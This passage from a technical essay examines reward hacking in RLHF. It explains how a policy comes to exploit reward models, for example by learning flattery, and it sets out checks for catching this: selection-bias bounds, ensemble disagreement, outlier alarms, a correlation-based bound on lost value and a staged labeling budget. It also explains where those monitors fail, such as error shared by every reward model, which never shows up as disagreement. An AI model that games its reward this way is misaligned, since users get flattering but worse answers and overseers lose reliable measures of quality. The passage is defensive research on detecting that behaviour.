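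*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) bounds this overstatement for a response chosen by a panel of reward models. Apart from any error common to all responses to the prompt, the highest score among $K$ candidates overstates that candidate's value by at most $s\sqrt{2\log K}$ on average, where $s$ measures the spread of the errors. The errors must average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, but they don't have to be independent. The same reasoning applies to checkpoints. The bound is 2.4 standard errors for 20 candidates and 3.5 for 400, so considering many more candidates raises it only modestly.

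The bound also covers a search in which each new candidate depends on earlier scores, as long as the errors still average zero given everything observed so far. A developer who keeps adjusting the training to improve the check's result can easily violate this condition.

### When the check becomes a proxy

Suppose again that the trusted raters give flattery 0.70 instead of 0.20, but are right about accurate and padded responses. A developer who uses their ratings to choose among the four policies in the three-response example would see the following:

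| Penalty $\tau$ | Average rating | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.722 | 0.712 |
| 0.20 | 0.756 | 0.726 |
| 0.10 | 0.770 | 0.700 |
| 0.05 | 0.749 | 0.504 |

The raters correctly rank the most heavily trained policy below the two lightly trained ones. But they give the highest rating to the policy trained at a penalty of 0.10, even though that policy is worse than the untrained model. The ratings now serve as a proxy for true value, and choosing the policy with the highest rating favors policies that the raters overrate.

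Fresh labels don't help here, because new ratings from the same people would again average 0.770. They do remove the overstatement due to chance, because the winner's luck doesn't carry over to a new sample.

Separate raters help to the extent that they make different mistakes. If a second group values flattery correctly, it will rate the chosen policy at 0.700. Having both groups rate about 340 of the policy's responses would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between their ratings. The developer would still have to find out which group is right. Afrin and Shihab show that when one stronger judge is the standard, random errors in its scores look exactly like an error shared by all the reward models being checked. With two independent standards, the developer can measure the reward models' errors against each one and calculate the covariance between the two sets of measurements.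 The standards' own errors then cancel on average. This is most credible when the standards work differently, such as an automatic check and a separate judge.

A withheld measure is one that nobody uses during development, such as a set of prompts in which the user is wrong. It stays informative only while its results don't affect training. If a model fails and the developer adjusts the training until a later version passes, the measure has become another selection target. This happens more slowly if the developer sees only whether each model passed or failed. Ten pass-or-fail results can distinguish at most 1,024 cases, so the developer learns far less from them about how to improve the next result than from ten precise scores.

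### Alarms that need no new labels

Labels are too expensive to collect at every checkpoint, but a developer can compute some warning signs from the model's responses alone.

The KL divergence from the starting policy is the check that needs the least extra computation, since many training algorithms already calculate it. Gao and colleagues found that true reward peaked at almost the same divergence for a larger policy as for a smaller one, so the divergence at the peak of an earlier, carefully labeled run could serve as a threshold. According to the law of Aouad and colleagues, the threshold should rise by about 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase in comparisons.

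KL divergence doesn't show which responses have become more common. In the three-response example, the policy trained at a penalty of 0.10 has a divergence of 0.35 nats and a true value of 0.700. A policy that gives 93.4% accurate responses and 6.6% flattering ones has both a larger divergence (0.49 nats) and a higher true value (0.760).

Disagreement among several reward models can reveal extrapolation error, because models trained in different ways may guess differently about unfamiliar responses. To see what it misses, write each of $J$ models' errors as a shared part $c$ plus an independent part $u_j$. Afrin and Shihab show that the variance of the panel's average error and the expected disagreement are then

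$$\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

Error that all the reward models share affects their average score but not their disagreement. If five reward models all wrongly score flattery at 0.95, training can exploit all five without making them disagree. No analysis of their scores can detect this error, because the scores would be the same if flattery really were worth 0.95.

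Disagreement can also cause false alarms. Models may disagree about how well a prompt can be answered at all, which doesn't affect the choice between responses to it. According to Afrin and Shihab, Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that uncertainty estimates from an ensemble of language reward models were only weakly related to the models' error. Adding models also helps less when their errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, five models average out errors about as well as 1.7 independent ones, and no number of models can do better than two independent ones.

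Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for unusual responses in a reward model's internal representation. They train the model to compress each response into a vector $s$ of 128 or 256 numbers, with a penalty for keeping information that doesn't help to predict preferences. They then measure how far each new response lies from the starting policy's responses:

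$$d^2=(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the starting policy's vectors. Deviations count more in directions where those vectors vary little. If the vectors are roughly normally distributed, $d^2$ follows a known distribution, and the method flags a response when fewer than 1% of the starting policy's responses would be that far from the mean. A rise in the share of flagged responses triggers the alarm.

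Miao and colleagues tested the idea with four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 15 datasets. They used GPT-4 to identify exploitative responses, meaning those that were repetitive, needlessly cautious or off-topic. These consistently appeared as outliers, while most other responses stayed close to the starting policy's. When the training target was an ordinary reward model, the share of responses flagged as outliers stayed low early in training and later rose sharply. On Llama 2 7B, using the alarm to stop training early gave a higher win rate than training to the end or adding a KL penalty.

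This is promising evidence that the method can detect obvious failures. However, Miao and colleagues show the separation mainly in plots, which don't give rates of missed detections or false alarms. GPT-4's criteria also didn't include flattery or convincing mistakes, which may look much more like good responses. The method requires the specially trained reward model, because outliers in an ordinary one didn't reliably correspond to exploitative responses.

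They also used the distance $d$ as a penalty during training, and the flagged share stayed low. This is weak evidence of quality, because the penalty directly discouraged responses that would be flagged. Their separate comparisons using GPT-4 are better evidence that the penalty helped. A developer who wants to keep the alarm informative should leave it out of the training target.

### What a correlation can guarantee

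None of these alarms measures how far true value could have fallen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives a limit on this drop from the correlation between learned and true reward under the starting policy. The developer can estimate this correlation once, from trusted labels, and reuse the estimate at every checkpoint.

Let $z$ and $\hat z$ be the true and learned rewards, each shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the starting policy $\pi_0$, and let $\rho>0$ be their correlation. The learned reward then splits into two parts:

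$$\hat z=\rho z+u$$

The remainder $u$ has mean 0 under $\pi_0$ and is uncorrelated with $z$. Since $\hat z$ has variance 1 and $\rho z$ has variance $\rho^2$, $u$ has variance $1-\rho^2$. Under a new policy $\pi$, the mean of $u$ may no longer be 0, and any increase in that mean raises the learned reward without raising the true reward.

The importance weight $w=\pi/\pi_0$ limits this increase. Because $w$ averages 1 and $u$ averages 0 under $\pi_0$,

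$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[u]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[wu]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[(w-1)u]\le\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(w)\,\mathrm{Var}(u)}=\sqrt{\chi^2\,(1-\rho^2)}$$

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, which says that a covariance can't exceed the product of the standard deviations. The quantity $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[w-1]$. It equals $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2]-1$, which is the variance of the importance weights. Substituting the limit on $u$ into the average of $\hat z=\rho z+u$ and rearranging gives

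$$\frac{V(\pi)-V(\pi_0)}{\sigma_r}\ge\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\hat V(\pi)-\hat V(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\hat r}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_{\hat r}$ are the standard deviations of true and learned reward under $\pi_0$. True value must have risen if the learned value has risen by more than $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$ standard deviations.

In the three-response example, $\rho=0.53$, $\sigma_r=0.121$ and $\sigma_{\hat r}=0.093$.

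| Penalty $\tau$ | $\chi^2$ | Lowest possible change in true value | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.21 | +0.011 | +0.014 |
| 0.10 | 1.01 | −0.013 | −0.012 |
| 0.05 | 11.4 | −0.300 | −0.208 |

The bound guarantees a gain from light training but not from heavier training. At the weakest penalty, the learned value has risen by 1.6 standard deviations, but the remainder could account for as much as 2.9.

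Estimating the correlation is the weak point of this check. A sample of 50 exactly labeled responses has a 36% chance of containing no flattery. The estimated correlation would then be 1, because the learned and true rewards of accurate and padded responses fall on a straight line, and the bound would wrongly guarantee a gain from any increase in learned value. Noisy labels lower the estimate instead. If ratings of the same response vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, the measured correlation falls to about 0.20, and the bound no longer guarantees a gain, even from light training. Averaging several ratings of each response would raise the measured correlation.

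For long text, $\chi^2$ has the same problem as reweighting, because a log's effective sample size is its size divided by $1+\chi^2$. With 500 tokens and a mean squared ratio of 1.01 per token, $\chi^2$ is about 144. Even at a correlation of 0.9, the learned value would have to rise by more than five standard deviations for the bound to guarantee a gain. Best-of-$n$ sampling is easier, because $\chi^2$ is $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$. If learned rewards follow the same normal distribution for every prompt, the bound guarantees a gain from the best of 4 responses when the correlation is above 0.42. The best of 16 requires 0.76, and the best of 64 requires 0.91.

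The bound also suggests a training penalty based on chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence. In the example, maximizing the bound's right-hand side produces the policy with 93.4% accurate and 6.6% flattering responses. Its true value is 0.760, compared with a maximum of about 0.727 under any KL penalty. Chi-squared divergence penalizes a large increase in the probability of a rare response much more heavily than KL does.

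Laidlaw and colleagues found that a chi-squared penalty had only a small advantage over a KL penalty in an RLHF experiment that used a larger reward model's scores as true reward. Median true reward over five runs was 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty. The starting policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. The experiment therefore strongly supports using some penalty, but it doesn't settle which is better, because the 0.13 difference between them is smaller than the standard deviation across the KL runs (0.27). Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the strength of each penalty by true reward, which a developer can't observe.

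The choice of divergence matters more for agents. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the starting policy eventually left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Comparing actions alone would miss this difference, so for agents the bound compares how often the two policies encounter each combination of situation and action. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio of these frequencies by training a classifier to tell the policies' behavior apart, so the classifier's errors can make the estimated bound wrong.

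### A label budget for one run

Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints, ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, and each rating takes five minutes. One reasonable plan is:

| Stage | Cost | Result that should stop the run or release |
|---|---|---|
| KL, disagreement and outliers at every checkpoint | Computing time | None alone, but an alarm triggers a labeled check |
| Ratings of the starting policy | 600 ratings | None (used for comparison) |
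| Four scheduled labeled checks, and up to two triggered by alarms | 200 ratings each | Rated value significantly below the starting policy's |
| Separate raters compare the chosen checkpoint with the starting policy | 600 ratings for each | The 95% interval includes a loss of more than 0.05 |
| Withheld prompts in which the user is wrong | 135 prompts per version | A significant rise in agreement with the user |
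| Release to a small random group | About 1,100 survey answers per version, a week after use | A significant rise in regret |
| Full release with a long-term holdout | About 19,000 users kept on the old version for six months | A significant fall in retention |

The ratings add up to at most 3,000, or 250 hours of work. The 600 ratings of the starting policy can also be used to estimate the correlation in the bound. In the example, they would cover about a dozen flattering responses.

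An alarm should trigger a labeled check rather than stop the run by itself, because a check takes only 200 ratings, while stopping for a false alarm would waste the whole run. If each of three alarms has a 1% false-positive rate at each checkpoint, the developer can expect an average of 0.6 false alarms per run, and checking them would take about 120 ratings. The scheduled checks are still needed because some errors don't trigger any alarm.

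With six possible checks, the Bonferroni correction sets each check's significance level at 0.8%. Each check then has an 80% chance of detecting a true value 0.085 below the starting policy's. In the three-response example, true value falls that far only when more than a quarter of responses are flattering. Comparing each checkpoint with the highest-rated earlier one would probably cause false alarms, because that earlier rating is probably too high.

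Stopping late mostly wastes computing time if the developer has saved the earlier checkpoints. The developer can go back to the labeled checkpoint with the highest rating. Because the checkpoint was chosen for its high rating, that rating will be too high by up to about 0.03, which the separate raters correct for with new ratings. A checkpoint exactly as good as the starting policy would pass their comparison about 82% of the time. If the chosen checkpoint fails and the developer tries another, the new one needs its own 600 ratings and a stricter level, because a second attempt is another chance to pass by luck.

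If 5% of people answer the regret survey, about 22,000 users have to receive each version to produce about 1,100 answers per version. The long-term holdout can be half the size of a group in an evenly split experiment when millions of people use the new version, because almost all of the uncertainty then comes from the holdout. A holdout of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a one-point fall in retention.

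By the time the holdout shows such a fall, most users will have had the new model for six months. The developer can still withdraw the model, and should check whether the early signals predicted the fall before using those signals to approve the next model.
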